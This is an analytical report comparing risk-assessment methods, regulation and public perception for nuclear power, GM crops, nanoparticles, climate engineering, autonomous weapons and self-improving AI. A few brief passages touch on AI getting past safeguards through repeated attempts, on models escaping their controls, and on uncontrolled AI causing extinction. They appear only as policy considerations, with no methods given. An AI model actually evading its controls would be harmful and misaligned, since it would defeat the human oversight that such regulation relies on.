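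Attackers increase the risk further because they can try repeatedly. If a model's safeguards fail for 1 request in 1,000, someone who makes 5,000 independent attempts has a more than 99% chance of getting past them at least once.

Another obstacle is that the uses of an AI model change, whereas a safety assessment normally begins with what the product is for. A power reactor makes heat, but customers use a general-purpose AI model for thousands of tasks and connect it to new tools after its release. Ziosi and colleagues found that methods for anticipating misuse were immature, and that most organisations did not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

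These obstacles are smaller for an autonomous weapon with one narrow job. Engineers can settle the design of a gun that shoots down missiles, test it in known conditions and count its errors. This would be harder if an army used a general-purpose language model to help choose targets.

### Borrowed words and invented numbers

Armies are already adopting such models, and *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) argues that they are doing so with weakened safety standards. The paper accuses AI companies of "safety revisionism", meaning that they use the vocabulary of safety engineering without its rigor. In engineering, a safety case is a documented argument that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Khlaaf and Myers West point out that nobody can judge what is safe enough until society has agreed on a limit on risk. Without one,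 they say, AI companies' claims only make their systems appear safe.

They also object to the companies setting the limit. They rely on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped to found risk analysis. Starr thought that technical experts in a democracy should estimate risks and leave society to decide which ones to accept. He did not keep strictly to this, since he recommended limiting each person's yearly risk of death from nuclear power to 1 in 10,000, with a design target of 1 in 100 million, the same figure as Russell's limit for extinction.

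Khlaaf and Myers West agree with Russell that AI needs limits from outside the industry, but they regard extinction as speculative. They think talk of extinction and of an arms race with China has helped companies escape ordinary safety rules. Their criticism of the companies' vocabulary is convincing whether or not extinction is a realistic danger. Their complaint about talk of extinction does not apply to Russell, who uses the danger to argue for stricter rules.

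A numerical limit could also give false assurance. If a regulator required the yearly risk of extinction to be below 1 in 100 million, companies would probably produce an estimate that met the limit. Reactor analysts had decades of data and still predicted far too few large releases, and an AI company would have far more freedom to choose its assumptions. Suppose a flawed safety argument would mean a 1% risk of extinction each year. Meeting the limit would then require the chance of a flaw to be below one in a million, which is more confidence than any argument about a new kind of software can justify.

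Regulators can avoid part of the problem by comparing risks instead of certifying them. Some nuclear regulators already judge a proposed change to a plant by how much it would raise the calculated risk, and Hungary allows no increase. A government could similarly require that each new AI model be no more likely to escape its controls, or to help an attacker, than the model it replaces. If analysts used the same method for both models, some of their errors would cancel out. But the comparison would miss new dangers that the older model was too weak to pose.

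### Inspectors from rival companies

Much of what makes nuclear plants safer can be done without estimating probabilities. *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* (Chen, 2026) reports that a former head of safety at OpenAI wants AI releases to be planned slowly and carefully, with several layers of protection.

American power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations after the Three Mile Island accident, because a disaster at any plant would have turned the public against them all. Experts from each company inspect the others' plants. *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), written by a member of the institute's advisory board, recommends a similar system for AI and credits the institute with making plants safer and more profitable. Bhardwaj, in *AI giants are one big mistake away from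 catastrophe*, also thinks AI companies could learn from the nuclear industry, since one reckless company may push the others to follow it.

Inspection by rivals would be harder to arrange in AI. Most American power companies had local monopolies in 1979, so they lost little by showing one another how they ran their plants. AI companies compete for the same customers, and according to the Los Angeles Times article, few of them are likely to lend out key staff or risk their trade secrets. The article suggests hiring independent engineers instead. The power companies also knew that the government could impose harsher rules if their own system failed. According to the article, probably no American government could now make that threat credible to AI companies.

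## By what rule should priorities be set?

A safety standard helps a regulator decide whether to allow a technology. A government with limited money and staff must also decide which dangers to work on first. It could rank them by expected loss, guard against the worst case, or spend where the next dollar does the most good.

### The $200 billion estimate

The Future of Humanity Institute's *Unprecedented Technological Risks* (2014), written by Oxford and Cambridge researchers, uses a five-step calculation of expected loss to argue for more work on the risks of new technologies. It covers synthetic biology, climate engineering, AI and small-scale factories of the kind Drexler imagined.

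1. The world produced about $70 trillion of goods and services a year.
2. Economists usually count future income for less than present income. At a discount rate of 3% a year, and with no growth, all future output is worth 70 / 0.03, or about $2,300 trillion today. The brief uses $2,000 trillion.
3. A global catastrophe would destroy a tenth of this value, or $200 trillion.
4. Participants in the 2008 Oxford conference put the chance of a catastrophe caused by technology at more than 10% over the century, or about 0.1% a year.
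5. The expected loss is 0.1% × $200 trillion = $200 billion a year.

The arithmetic is right, but the answer depends heavily on the discount rate. At 1% the loss would be $700 billion a year, and at 5% it would be $140 billion. World output has passed $100 trillion since 2014, which alone would raise the estimated loss to more than $300 billion. The 10% estimate comes from people who chose to attend a conference on catastrophes.

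Even if every input were right, $200 billion would be the value of removing the whole risk, so it would be too much to spend on removing only part of it. The calculation also can't rank the four technologies, because they share a single probability. And because it measures harm by lost output, it counts a death in a poor country for less than one in a rich country, a problem that counting deaths avoids.

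### How wrong would the AI estimates have to be?

The 10,000 deaths projected for Chernobyl and Fukushima average about 140 a year over the seventy years of commercial nuclear power. The worst accident in the reactor studies, which would kill 100,000 people, adds about 40 a year if it is a hundred times more likely than calculated. Together, rounded up, these give 200 expected deaths a year from reactor accidents.

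For AI, the tournament's superforecasters gave a 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100. Over the 78 years from 2022 that is about 0.005% a year, and multiplying by 8.2 billion people gives 400,000 expected deaths a year. The AI experts' 3% gives 3.2 million. Reactor accidents would rank higher only if the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 were below

78 × 200 / 8.2 billion = about 1 in 500,000.

| Estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 | Expected deaths a year, people alive now | How far it must fall for reactors to rank higher | The same, counting 500 trillion future people |
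|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 0.38% | 400,000 | 2,000-fold | 120 million-fold |
| AI experts, 3% | 3.2 million | 16,000-fold | 1 billion-fold |

Even the lowest estimate in Rose Hadshar's list, 0.0005% by 2120, comes to about 400 expected deaths a year, twice the figure for reactors. The comparison also leaves out AI disasters that kill fewer than everyone, and including them would widen the gap.

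The AI estimates could be 2,000 times too high, since the public's answers fell by far more than that when the question asked for odds. But someone who puts reactors first has to be very sure of the argument that AI risk is low. If that argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being badly wrong, and the risk in that case is 1%, the overall risk is 1 in 100,000, five times the break-even point.

### Counting people who have not been born

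Extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing. The astronomer Carl Sagan, quoted by the Future of Humanity Institute, calculated that about 500 trillion people would live over the next ten million years if the population stayed the same and each person lived for about a century. If each of them counts as much as a person alive now, the break-even probability falls to about 1 in 32 billion. Nobody can tell a risk that small from zero, so AI would rank above reactors almost regardless of the evidence.

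Much depends on how one counts people not yet born. Suppose 82 million people are born each year, enough to keep the population at 8.2 billion if everyone lives for a century. At the brief's 3% discount rate, all future births together count as only 2.7 billion people, so including them raises the loss from extinction by a third. Many philosophers think it wrong to value people less because they will be born later. Others think that preventing a birth harms nobody. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) cites Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who argues that extinction would be bad because of the suffering and trauma it could cause, and that the billions who would never be born are not a reason against it.

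AI ranks above reactors on the published estimates, whichever view of future people is right. The choice of view matters much more to someone who thinks the risk from AI is below 1 in 500,000.

### Guarding against the worst case

Precautionary rules are meant for cases where nobody trusts the probabilities. The simplest is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, regardless of how likely the outcomes are.

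Taken literally, maximin forbids almost everything. In 1974 astronomers at the Arecibo telescope in Puerto Rico sent a radio message towards stars 25,000 light years away. Baum points out that nobody knows if contacting aliens is safe. If the mere possibility of hostile aliens is enough to decide the matter, the astronomers should not have sent the message. But someone could equally imagine friendly aliens whose advice would save humanity, which would be a reason to send it. For each of the six technologies, someone can likewise imagine both a catastrophe it would cause and one it would prevent.

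| Technology | Conceivable disaster from using it | Conceivable disaster from giving it up |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plants | A war wrecks several plants and leaves large cities uninhabitable | Extra coal burning pushes the climate past a point of no return |
| GM crops | A trait shared by most crops fails, causing famine | Pests destroy conventional harvests, causing famine |
| Nanoparticles | A new particle kills soil microbes around the world | Batteries improve too slowly to limit warming |
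| Climate engineering | A war stops the spraying and the survivors starve | Unchecked warming ends civilisation |
| Autonomous weapons | Drones set off a nuclear war | An enemy invades a country that gave them up, and the war turns nuclear |
| Self-improving AI | A system that nobody controls kills everyone | A pandemic that AI could have stopped kills everyone |

All twelve of these disasters are at least possible, so possibility alone gives no reason to prioritize one column over the other. The ruin argument against GM crops has the same weakness unless its supporters can say which risks are too small to consider.

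The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed in 2006 that maximin is reasonable only when four conditions hold:

- nobody has reliable probabilities;
- people care little about what they could gain beyond the result that the cautious option guarantees;
- the other options have unacceptable worst outcomes;
- the worst outcomes are realistic.

Nuclear plants do not meet the condition about probabilities, because there is a long accident record and physics limits how much a reactor can release. A worldwide disaster from existing GM crops or nanoparticles is not realistic. A new stiff fibre that resembles asbestos is a better candidate for precaution, though on a smaller scale, especially if a safer material would do the same job.

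Climate engineering meets all four conditions only if warming stays mild, since people would then give up little by not spraying. In a very hot world, they would give up too much. Whether autonomous weapons meet the conditions depends on their task. A ship's gun that automatically shoots down missiles poses little threat to the world, but letting software order a nuclear launch would save a few minutes at most and could cause a nuclear war.

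With self-improving AI, the probabilities are unreliable and the worst outcome is unacceptable. People disagree about whether extinction is a realistic possibility, and the possible gains are enormous. But a pause of a few years would only delay most of those gains, so the conditions support a pause much better than a permanent ban.

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein criticises strong versions of the precautionary principle because doing nothing is risky too, as the table illustrates. For catastrophes, he would start from expected loss, including unlikely worst cases and their knock-on effects, and then add a margin, as people do when they buy insurance. A homeowner with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of losing a $300,000 house has an expected loss of $300 a year but may reasonably pay $500 for cover. Sunstein would also spend more to avoid irreversible steps. He accepts maximin, which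 means choosing the option with the least bad worst case, when the probabilities are unknown and the worst case is terrible, provided that avoiding it doesn't cost too much.

Gardiner's conditions are harder to apply to AI, because they give no clear answer when people care a lot about the gains. Under Sunstein's approach, a government can do more or less depending on what each measure costs. It might require outside testing at once, since testing is cheap, but demand better evidence before ordering a long halt. Somebody still has to decide how large the extra margin should be, though, and there is no insurance market for extinction from which to estimate a price.

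### Where the next dollar does most good

Both expected loss and precaution rank dangers by how bad they are. A government with money left to spend needs to know how much difference the money would make. Charities influenced by effective altruism often split this question into three parts:

good done per extra dollar = scale × tractability × neglectedness.

Scale is the harm that solving the whole problem would prevent. Tractability is the percentage of the problem solved by a 1% increase in spending. Neglectedness is the percentage by which one extra dollar raises current spending, so it is high when few people are working on the problem.

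A hypothetical comparison shows how a small risk can take priority over a larger one. The expected deaths from AI are based on the superforecasters' estimates. Those from a new fibre assume that nanotubes are as deadly as asbestos and that people handle them as carelessly as they handled asbestos.

| | Self-improving AI | New asbestos-like fibre |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths a year | 400,000 | 700 |
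| Current spending on safety | $1 billion | $10 million |
| Fall in risk if spending rises by 1% | 0.01% | 0.5% |
| Deaths prevented per extra $1 million | 4 | 35 |

The AI risk is more than 500 times as large as the fibre risk, but the next million dollars would be better spent on the fibre, because researchers know how to test fibres on animals and a factory can switch to a shorter or more flexible type. This ranking could change, since nobody has measured how much extra spending reduces the AI risk. If the same 1% rise in spending cut that risk by 0.1% instead of 0.01%, the extra million would prevent 40 deaths and AI would come first.

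The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the $10 million at which American agencies value a life. At that value, a person should be willing to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death, which is more than a year's output per person. He compares AI with COVID-19, when Americans gave up about 4% of a year's output in response to a 0.3% risk of death.

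Jones then allows for the chance that spending achieves little. In his simplest version, the amount worth spending as a share of consumption is

effectiveness × risk × value of life = 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%.

The 0.01 means that 1% more spending cuts the risk by 0.01%, and the 180 is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of average consumption. In his full model, a 1% risk of extinction over the next decade justifies spending 15.8% of output each year. He finds that spending at least 1% of output is worthwhile in most scenarios, even if future generations are given no weight, but that the best amount is zero when the risk is low and spending is ineffective.

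With Jones's other baseline assumptions, spending is worthwhile only if the risk over the next decade is above about 0.24%, and the tournament's forecasts fall on both sides of that threshold. If the risk is spread evenly over time, the AI experts' 3% by 2100 is about 0.39% a decade, which would justify spending roughly 5% of output. The superforecasters' 0.38% by 2100 is only about 0.05% a decade, and optimal spending in the model would then be zero.

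That zero should not be taken literally, because Jones assumes that spending a whole year's output would remove half of the avoidable risk, and that the first million dollars reduces the risk only slightly more than the last. But in a young field, the first researchers probably pick the most promising projects, so a small budget could be worthwhile even if a huge one was not.

Figures for current spending are incomplete. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission alone has a budget of about $1 billion a year. Research on reflecting sunlight has averaged about $18 million a year worldwide since 2007. For AI, *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) cites an estimate that 1 to 3% of publications are about safety, but that is a share of papers, not of spending. Safety spending on GM crops, nanoparticles and autonomous weapons is spread among companies, regulators and armies, and has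 no comparable total.

Countries are likely to spend too little on preventing rare catastrophes. The Future of Humanity Institute observes that a country that reduces a global risk pays the whole cost but receives only part of the benefit. The industries that would have to follow new rules lobby against them, while the people who would benefit are spread across the world or not yet born. But a problem may be neglected because it is trivial or because nothing can be done about it, so neglect alone does not make it a good investment.

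Participants in the 2022 tournament seem to have distinguished between total and extra spending in this way. When asked to divide an additional $10,000 among catastrophic risks, both superforecasters and experts gave the largest share to AI. When asked at the end to divide $50 billion as if nobody were spending anything yet, superforecasters gave more to nuclear weapons. Someone who gives AI a low probability can therefore still think it deserves the next dollar. The same reasoning doesn't justify cutting spending on reactor safety, because that spending may be why the remaining risk is small.

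### What people give up by saying no

All three rules can mislead a government that looks only at harm. Baum asks whether his readers would play Russian roulette for a million dollars. Most would refuse, but someone who was broke and had an illness they couldn't afford to treat might accept. He calls the same choice on the scale of civilisation the "great downside dilemma". A technology could greatly improve human life or destroy it, and refusing it means living with the problems it might have solved.

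Suppose an AI had a 50% chance of killing everyone and a 50% chance of doubling the population with no loss in quality of life. The expected population would be the same with or without it. If the chance of doubling were 51% and the chance of extinction 49%, the expected population would be 2% higher with the AI, so a rule that only maximises expected population would favour launching it. Maximin would rule out launching it, provided that humanity is otherwise safe.

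But humanity may also face other dangers. Baum also imagines an AI with a 50% chance of killing everyone, in a world where humanity has a 60% chance of dying out from something else. If the AI would remove all the other dangers, launching it would raise humanity's chance of survival from 40% to 50%.

This argument depends on the estimates of the other dangers. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median superforecaster put the risk of extinction from all causes at 1% by 2100. Subtracting 0.38% for AI leaves roughly 0.6%, so launching AI would have to remove about 60% of the other risk to avoid raising the total. The median expert gave all causes 6%, and AI experts gave AI 3%. That leaves 3% for the other dangers, and AI would have to remove almost all of it. On Ord's figures the other dangers come to about 7%, less than the 10% he gives AI, so even an AI that removed them all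 would raise the total risk. These subtractions are rough, because medians do not add up exactly.

Waiting may also be better than launching the AI now or never launching it. In Baum's example, ten years of research would cut the AI's risk from 50% to 20%, while other dangers would carry a 5% risk during those years. The chance of survival would then be 0.95 × 0.8, or 76%.

Economists disagree about how much risk the benefits could justify. Growiec and Prettner calculate that even if AI raised economic growth to 30% a year, a government acting in everyone's interest should accept a one-off extinction risk only if it were below 0.28%. However, Jones found in earlier work that people might reasonably accept fairly large risks if AI also reduced deaths from other causes. Extra income means less to people who are already rich, but extra years of life keep their value, so an AI that cured cancer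 would justify more risk than one that only made people wealthier.

Baum adds that cutting emissions or reducing poverty would make both climate engineering and a hasty AI launch less tempting.

### Who takes the risk, and can anyone undo it?

Expected loss does not account for whether people chose a risk or had it forced on them. People living near a reactor use its electricity and can vote for the government that licenses it. Workers who handle nanotubes are paid for the job, though they may not know the danger. Villagers under an autonomous drone get nothing in return for the risk. Climate engineering could help most of the world but harm farmers in a monsoon region who never agreed to it. A company that builds a dangerous AI system puts everyone at risk, including people who never use AI, while its owners receive much of the profit.

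A more practical test than unanimous consent is whether the people at risk have some say through their governments and whether those who profit pay for the damage. Nobody can ask eight billion people for permission, and letting any one of them refuse would stop every large project, even those that save lives. The Oxford brief proposed requiring institutes that do dangerous research to insure against a catastrophic accident. That would work for a laboratory leak but not for an extinction, because no insurer could cover the loss.

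Reversible decisions need less caution because people can correct their mistakes. An operator can close a reactor, though contaminated land may stay empty for decades. A factory can stop making a nanofibre, but people who have already inhaled it may still fall ill. Climate engineering becomes harder to stop as it offsets more warming. A company that publishes an AI model for anyone to download can't get the copies back.

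Risks also affect one another. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that safe and powerful AI could automate many measures against other catastrophes. A less safe system could make those catastrophes more likely, for instance by helping someone design a pathogen. Cremer and Kemp would therefore ask how much a hazard raises the overall chance of extinction, given the weaknesses of the society it strikes. They think it naive to ask whether a hazard is an existential risk by itself.

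Links between risks can change where money should go. Preventing nuclear war would save the people the war would kill and remove one of the main ways a climate engineering programme could stop permanently. Counting only the deaths from the bombs would therefore undervalue prevention.

### Should governments rank by expected loss at all?

Cremer and Kemp think existential risk researchers rely too much on expected value, which is like expected loss but also counts benefits. They make three main objections.

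Critics object that expected-value calculations work worst when probabilities are small and poorly known, as they are for most existential risks. Toby Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe this century has been widely quoted, but critics see no way to check it and say that using a number makes a guess look scientific. They also object that somebody has to choose what counts as valuable. A calculation that includes trillions of future people relies on a moral view that most of the public may not share, and readers who see only the result can't tell that it does.

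Their third objection is that huge stakes can overwhelm any probability. In the thought experiment Pascal's mugging, a stranger claims to be a wizard and offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange for a wallet. Even if the chance that he is telling the truth is only one in a trillion, the expected gain is a million days, or about 2,700 years. Philosophers call a theory fanatical if it lets such tiny chances decide everything. The break-even figure of 1 in 32 billion shows that the problem can arise in a real comparison.

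Cremer and Kemp suggest setting a threshold of plausibility and spending little on anything below it. They warn that a field that searches for a single hazard able to kill everyone "will end up writing science fiction". They also complain that well-documented dangers such as climate change receive less attention than AI partly because nobody can rule out the more speculative stories.

The usual reply to the charge of Pascal's mugging is that AI is far too likely to kill everyone for the charge to apply. Cremer and Kemp answer that this helps only with AI, and only if one trusts the estimates. That is fair, but the estimates can be rough. Even if only people alive today count, AI ranks above reactors unless its risk is below 1 in 500,000. Jones's case for spending also gives no weight to future generations. The mugging objection is therefore strong against arguments that depend on trillions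 of unborn people, but much weaker against the case for working on AI.

Some philosophers accept fanaticism because the ways of avoiding it also lead to odd results. With a plausibility threshold of 1 in 1,000, for example, a government would act on a risk of 1 in 500 but ignore the same risk if an official divided it into ten separate scenarios of 1 in 5,000 each. Applying the threshold also requires a rough estimate of probability. A government that refuses to estimate probabilities still has to set budgets, and its judgement about the risks is then harder to see and challenge.

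Cremer and Kemp are more convincing when they warn that responses to risk can also be dangerous. They cite a study which found that more people died in natural disasters where leaders used more emergency powers, even after accounting for the severity of the disaster. They also dispute the common assumption that nobody can stop a technology. Their example is the 1976 treaty against hostile changes to the environment, which seems to have curtailed military research on weather control. A ranking that leaves out moratoria, or the harm that emergency measures can do, may lead to the wrong action even if it orders the risks correctly.

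### The six technologies under each rule

The rankings in this table are judgements, and several are close. Expected loss counts only people alive today. Precaution means maximin under Gardiner's conditions. The last column assumes that extra work on AI reduces the risk at least a little. Up and down arrows mark rankings higher or lower than under expected loss.

| Technology | Expected loss | Precaution | Next dollar |
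|---|---|---|---|
| Self-improving AI | 1: 400,000 to 3.2 million deaths a year on the tournament's figures | 1: strong case for a pause, weaker for a ban | 1: falls sharply if extra work achieves little |
| Autonomous weapons | 2: mostly through nuclear war, with no reliable figure | 3 ↓: applies mainly to nuclear command and warning | 2: keeping AI out of launch decisions costs little |
| Climate engineering | 3: depends on whether anyone deploys it, and could save lives overall | 2 ↑: easy to forgo while warming is mild | 3: research funding is small |
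| Nuclear plants | 4: about 200 deaths a year | 5 ↓: the record allows ordinary comparison of costs and benefits | 6 ↓: operators and regulators already spend heavily |
| Nanoparticles | 5: up to 700 deaths a year if nanotubes matched asbestos, probably far fewer | 4 ↑: applies to new stiff, durable fibres | 4 ↑: testing new fibres is cheap |
| GM crops | 6: no known deaths from eating approved crops | 6: a global disaster is not realistic for existing crops | 5 ↑: reserves of conventional seed are cheap |

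## Why do public concern and regulation follow a different order?

Self-improving AI ranks first under all three rules, while GM crops rank last or nearly last. Yet a company needs official permission to run a reactor or, in Europe, to plant a GM crop, but not to release an advanced AI model. Researchers have asked for half a century why people and governments worry about some dangers out of proportion to the number of people they kill.

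### Starr's thousandfold difference

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer acceptable risk from people's behaviour. He reasoned that society finds a tolerable balance between a technology's benefits and its deaths by trial and error, so accident statistics should show that balance. For each activity, he compared deaths per hour of exposure with an estimate of the benefit in dollars.

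He concluded that people seemed to accept risks about 1,000 times greater when they chose them, as skiers do, than when someone else imposed them. He also concluded that acceptable risk seemed to rise with the cube of the benefit, so people would accept eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, reworked Starr's data and found that neither his exponent nor his ratio between voluntary and imposed risks was reliable. The curve for imposed risks was fitted to four points, and one of them, natural hazards, had no measured benefit. Without that point, acceptable imposed risk rose with roughly the sixth power of the benefit, while the best fit for voluntary risks was a power of 1.8. The two curves crossed, so no single ratio could describe the gap between them.

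Estimates of the benefits were uncertain too. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per person a year by estimating how much national income would be lost without it. Otway and Cohen showed that valuing it by the industry's output gave about $100. Under Starr's rule that acceptable risk rises with the cube of the benefit, that change would cut the acceptable risk by a factor of 1,000, as much as the gap between chosen and imposed risks.

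They still thought that choice and personal control mattered. Their deeper objection was that statistics record the risks people ran but not what people believed about them. For example, many asbestos workers appeared to accept a danger that nobody had explained to them.

### Dread and unfamiliarity

In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their spouses to judge 30 activities and technologies. Some rated the risk of dying from each, giving the safest a score of 10 and scoring the others in proportion. Everyone also rated each activity or technology on nine characteristics, using seven-point scales. These included whether the risk was voluntary, new, controllable or likely to kill many people at once.

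Ratings of several risk characteristics rose and fell together, so two factors, dread and unfamiliarity, could summarise most of the pattern. Dread covers catastrophic potential, fatal consequences and gut-level fear, and in later studies also lack of control and an unfair distribution of risks and benefits. Unfamiliarity covers whether a risk is new, delayed, invisible or poorly understood.

Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987) brought the results to a wide audience. The League members and a group of students both ranked nuclear power the riskiest of the 30 items. A group of experts, whose answers followed annual deaths more closely, ranked it 20th and motor vehicles first. On a map of 81 hazards, reactor accidents scored high on both factors and extremely high on dread. DNA technology was among the least familiar hazards but was less dreaded than reactor accidents. The term then meant genetic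 engineering in general, since farmers were not yet growing GM crops commercially.

*What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) repeated the 1978 study with 75 Americans recruited online in 2013. The order of perceived risks had barely changed (the rank correlation was 0.83), and nuclear power ranked second, after handguns. The table compares nuclear power with cars and with X-rays, which also involve radiation.

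| | Nuclear power | Motor vehicles | X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | 64 | 50 | 20 |
| Imposed rather than chosen (1–7) | 5.1 | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| Kills many at once (1–7) | 6.0 | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| Dread (1–7) | 5.3 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| How many times safer it should be | 2.5–2.7 | 4.7–7.9 | 0.8–1.1 |

Surprisingly, the last row shows that people thought nuclear power riskier than cars but wanted the risk from cars reduced more. In 1978, the riskier an activity seemed, the more people wanted its risk reduced, but in 2013 that link was too weak to be statistically significant. The sample was small, and only 33 people rated the risks. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat a high risk rating as a demand for stricter rules.

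*Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception* (Hussain, Mata and Wulff, 2024) extended the method to 1,004 sources of risk, including AI, nuclear energy and vaccination. The nine characteristics accounted for about 82% of the differences in their average risk ratings. Most of this explanatory power came from one factor, which resembled dread. Newness and lack of knowledge were related to this factor at least as strongly as to a second one, so the division into dread and unfamiliarity may not hold for a longer list that includes newer technologies.

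*Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication*, a critical review, argues that psychometric studies leave most of the variation in perceived risk unexplained, and that novelty matters little. Part of the conflict with Hussain and colleagues' findings probably arises because they predicted the average rating of each hazard, which hides disagreements between individuals. The nine characteristics can explain why people in general fear reactors more than X-rays without explaining why one neighbour fears a reactor and another does not.

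### What recent polls asked

In June 2025 the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 American adults how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel. Half were more concerned than excited, 10% were more excited than concerned, and 38% felt both equally. Pew asked people in 25 countries a similar question that spring. In the median country 34% were more concerned than excited, but the figure ranged from 16% in South Korea to 50% in the United States and Italy. The question covers many concerns, from job losses to false news, so it doesn't measure fear of extinction specifically.

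In a March 2025 Gallup poll, 61% of Americans favoured nuclear energy as one of the ways to provide electricity for the United States, and 35% opposed it. Support had been as low as 44% in 2016. Someone can favour nuclear energy while thinking it dangerous, for instance because they worry more about climate change or electricity bills.

The best international comparison of views on GM food is a Pew survey from 2019 and 2020. It asked people in 20 countries and territories whether GM foods were generally safe or unsafe to eat, or whether they didn't know enough to say. Across the 20 places, a median of 48% said unsafe, 13% said safe and 37% said they didn't know enough.

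Researchers led from Aarhus University in Denmark surveyed more than 30,000 people in 30 countries about ten climate engineering methods that remove carbon or reflect sunlight. They reported in 2024 that support for reflecting sunlight was higher in poorer countries than in richer ones. People in hot, poor countries have more to gain from cooling, but most respondents had probably never heard of the methods.

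These questions are about different things (feelings, support for a policy, and safety), so the percentages can't be ranked against each other. But they do show that a technology's place on Slovic's map doesn't determine whether people want to use it.

### What the law requires before use

An American power company must get a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission before it builds a reactor and before it runs one, though it can apply for both together. It must submit a detailed safety analysis, and government inspectors monitor the plant until it closes. Review can take years. NuScale applied for approval of its small reactor design at the end of 2016 and received the final certificate in January 2023. The certificate approved the design but did not permit construction.

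In the EU, a company needs authorisation before it sells or grows a conventional GM crop, although new rules will exempt many gene-edited plants. American law is looser. The food regulator's safety consultation is voluntary, although companies normally complete it. However, a crop that makes its own insecticide needs approval as a pesticide. A 2022 survey for the seed industry put the average cost of bringing a new GM trait to market at $115 million, more than a third of it for regulatory work.

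Developers of the most powerful AI models have legal duties but don't need a licence. Under the EU's AI Act, they must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. The Commission can fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. California's 2025 law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Both laws let a company decide for itself whether a model is safe enough to release.

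The AI Act excludes systems used only for military purposes. Armed forces have their own controls, so the government that wants a weapon also approves it. Khlaaf and Myers West note that an American military standard defines acceptable levels of risk for equipment. A 2023 Pentagon directive requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but the department can waive the review in urgent cases.

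History explains much of the difference. Congress created the licensing system for private reactors in 1954, when the government already controlled nuclear materials. A reactor is also easy to license because it stays in one place and has one owner. Regulators tightened the rules after accidents. Slovic pointed out that a small accident in an unfamiliar system can alarm people more than a deadly train crash, because they take it as a sign of worse to come. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) describes how psychological and social reactions can turn an event that experts consider minor into one with large effects on society and the economy. The Three Mile Island accident released little radiation but changed how the whole American nuclear industry operated.

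Regulation therefore lags behind opinion as well as evidence. Most Americans support nuclear energy, yet reactors still need licences, while advanced AI needs none even though half of Americans are more concerned than excited about it. *Lessons for Artificial Intelligence from Other Global Risks*, a summary by the American research institute GCRI, draws on the history of biotechnology, nuclear weapons, global warming and asteroids. It concludes that even an extremely severe risk may not be enough to make governments act, and that success often depends on winning over those who stand to lose, who in the case of AI include the companies building it.

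### A mild hazard or good safeguards?

Critics of strict regulation often cite a good safety record as evidence that the rules are unnecessary. But few deaths may mean that the technology was never very dangerous, or that the rules are working. What the record measures is residual risk, the risk that remains after existing safeguards have done their work:

residual risk = harm without safeguards × share that safeguards fail to prevent.

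Suppose two technologies each kill ten people a year, so their accident records look identical. Without safeguards, the first would kill 20 and the second 10,000, which means the safeguards prevent half the deaths from the first and 99.9% of those from the second. If the share prevented drops by one percentage point for both, the first still kills about ten people a year, but the second kills 110.

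Public opinion also partly reflects how much risk people think remains after safety measures are in place. In 1978, half of people's judgements were that an activity should be safer, but by 2013 this had fallen to 26%. Fox-Glassman and Weber think the most likely reason is that regulation and better technology had made many of the activities safer. However, the two samples differed, and the League members surveyed in 1978 may have been more demanding.

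To tell a mild hazard from a well-controlled one, we need to look at cases where safeguards were absent or failed. For reactors, the invented plant used earlier to explain core damage frequency gives an idea of the difference. It lost its grid connection once in 20 years, and with two backup generators the fuel melted in this way 4 times in a million reactor-years. Without generators, the frequency would be

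1/20 × 1/5 = 1 in 100 per reactor-year,

or 2,500 times higher. In a fleet of 440 such reactors, that would mean more than four meltdowns a year. History points the same way. The containment held at Three Mile Island, while Chernobyl had none and contaminated large parts of Europe. The reactors and the accidents differed in other ways too, so the comparison can't show exactly how much containment reduces harm. But reactors' low death toll clearly depends on their safeguards.

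The evidence mostly suggests that GM crops are a mild hazard. When controls failed, as with StarLink maize and escaped canola, investigators found no serious harm to health or the countryside. Conventional breeders also produce new varieties with much less testing, and harmful ones have been rare. Testing has still prevented some harm by stopping the Brazil nut soybean.

This conclusion applies only to the traits farmers have grown. A food crop that makes a drug could be far more harmful than one that resists insects. In 2002 American inspectors found traces of maize among soybeans in Nebraska. The company ProdiGene had engineered the maize to make a pig vaccine, and the authorities had about 500,000 bushels of soybeans destroyed. Regulators could therefore relax the rules for familiar traits while keeping strict ones for crops like these.

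AI's record is harder to interpret because companies' safeguards and the limits of past models have both reduced harm. Even if those limits prevented more harm than the safeguards did, they would prevent less as models improved.

### A bias to correct, or a demand for consent?

Zeckhauser and Viscusi (1990) argue in *Risk Within Reason* that society's priorities are badly wrong. They say people overreact to unlikely but striking dangers and to new technologies whose risks are hard to estimate, and do too little about cars and diet. The philosopher Mark Sagoff gave an example from a time when about 50,000 Americans a year died on the roads. The country spent about $5 million per life saved on radiation protection but did very little about drunk driving, a factor in at least half of those deaths.

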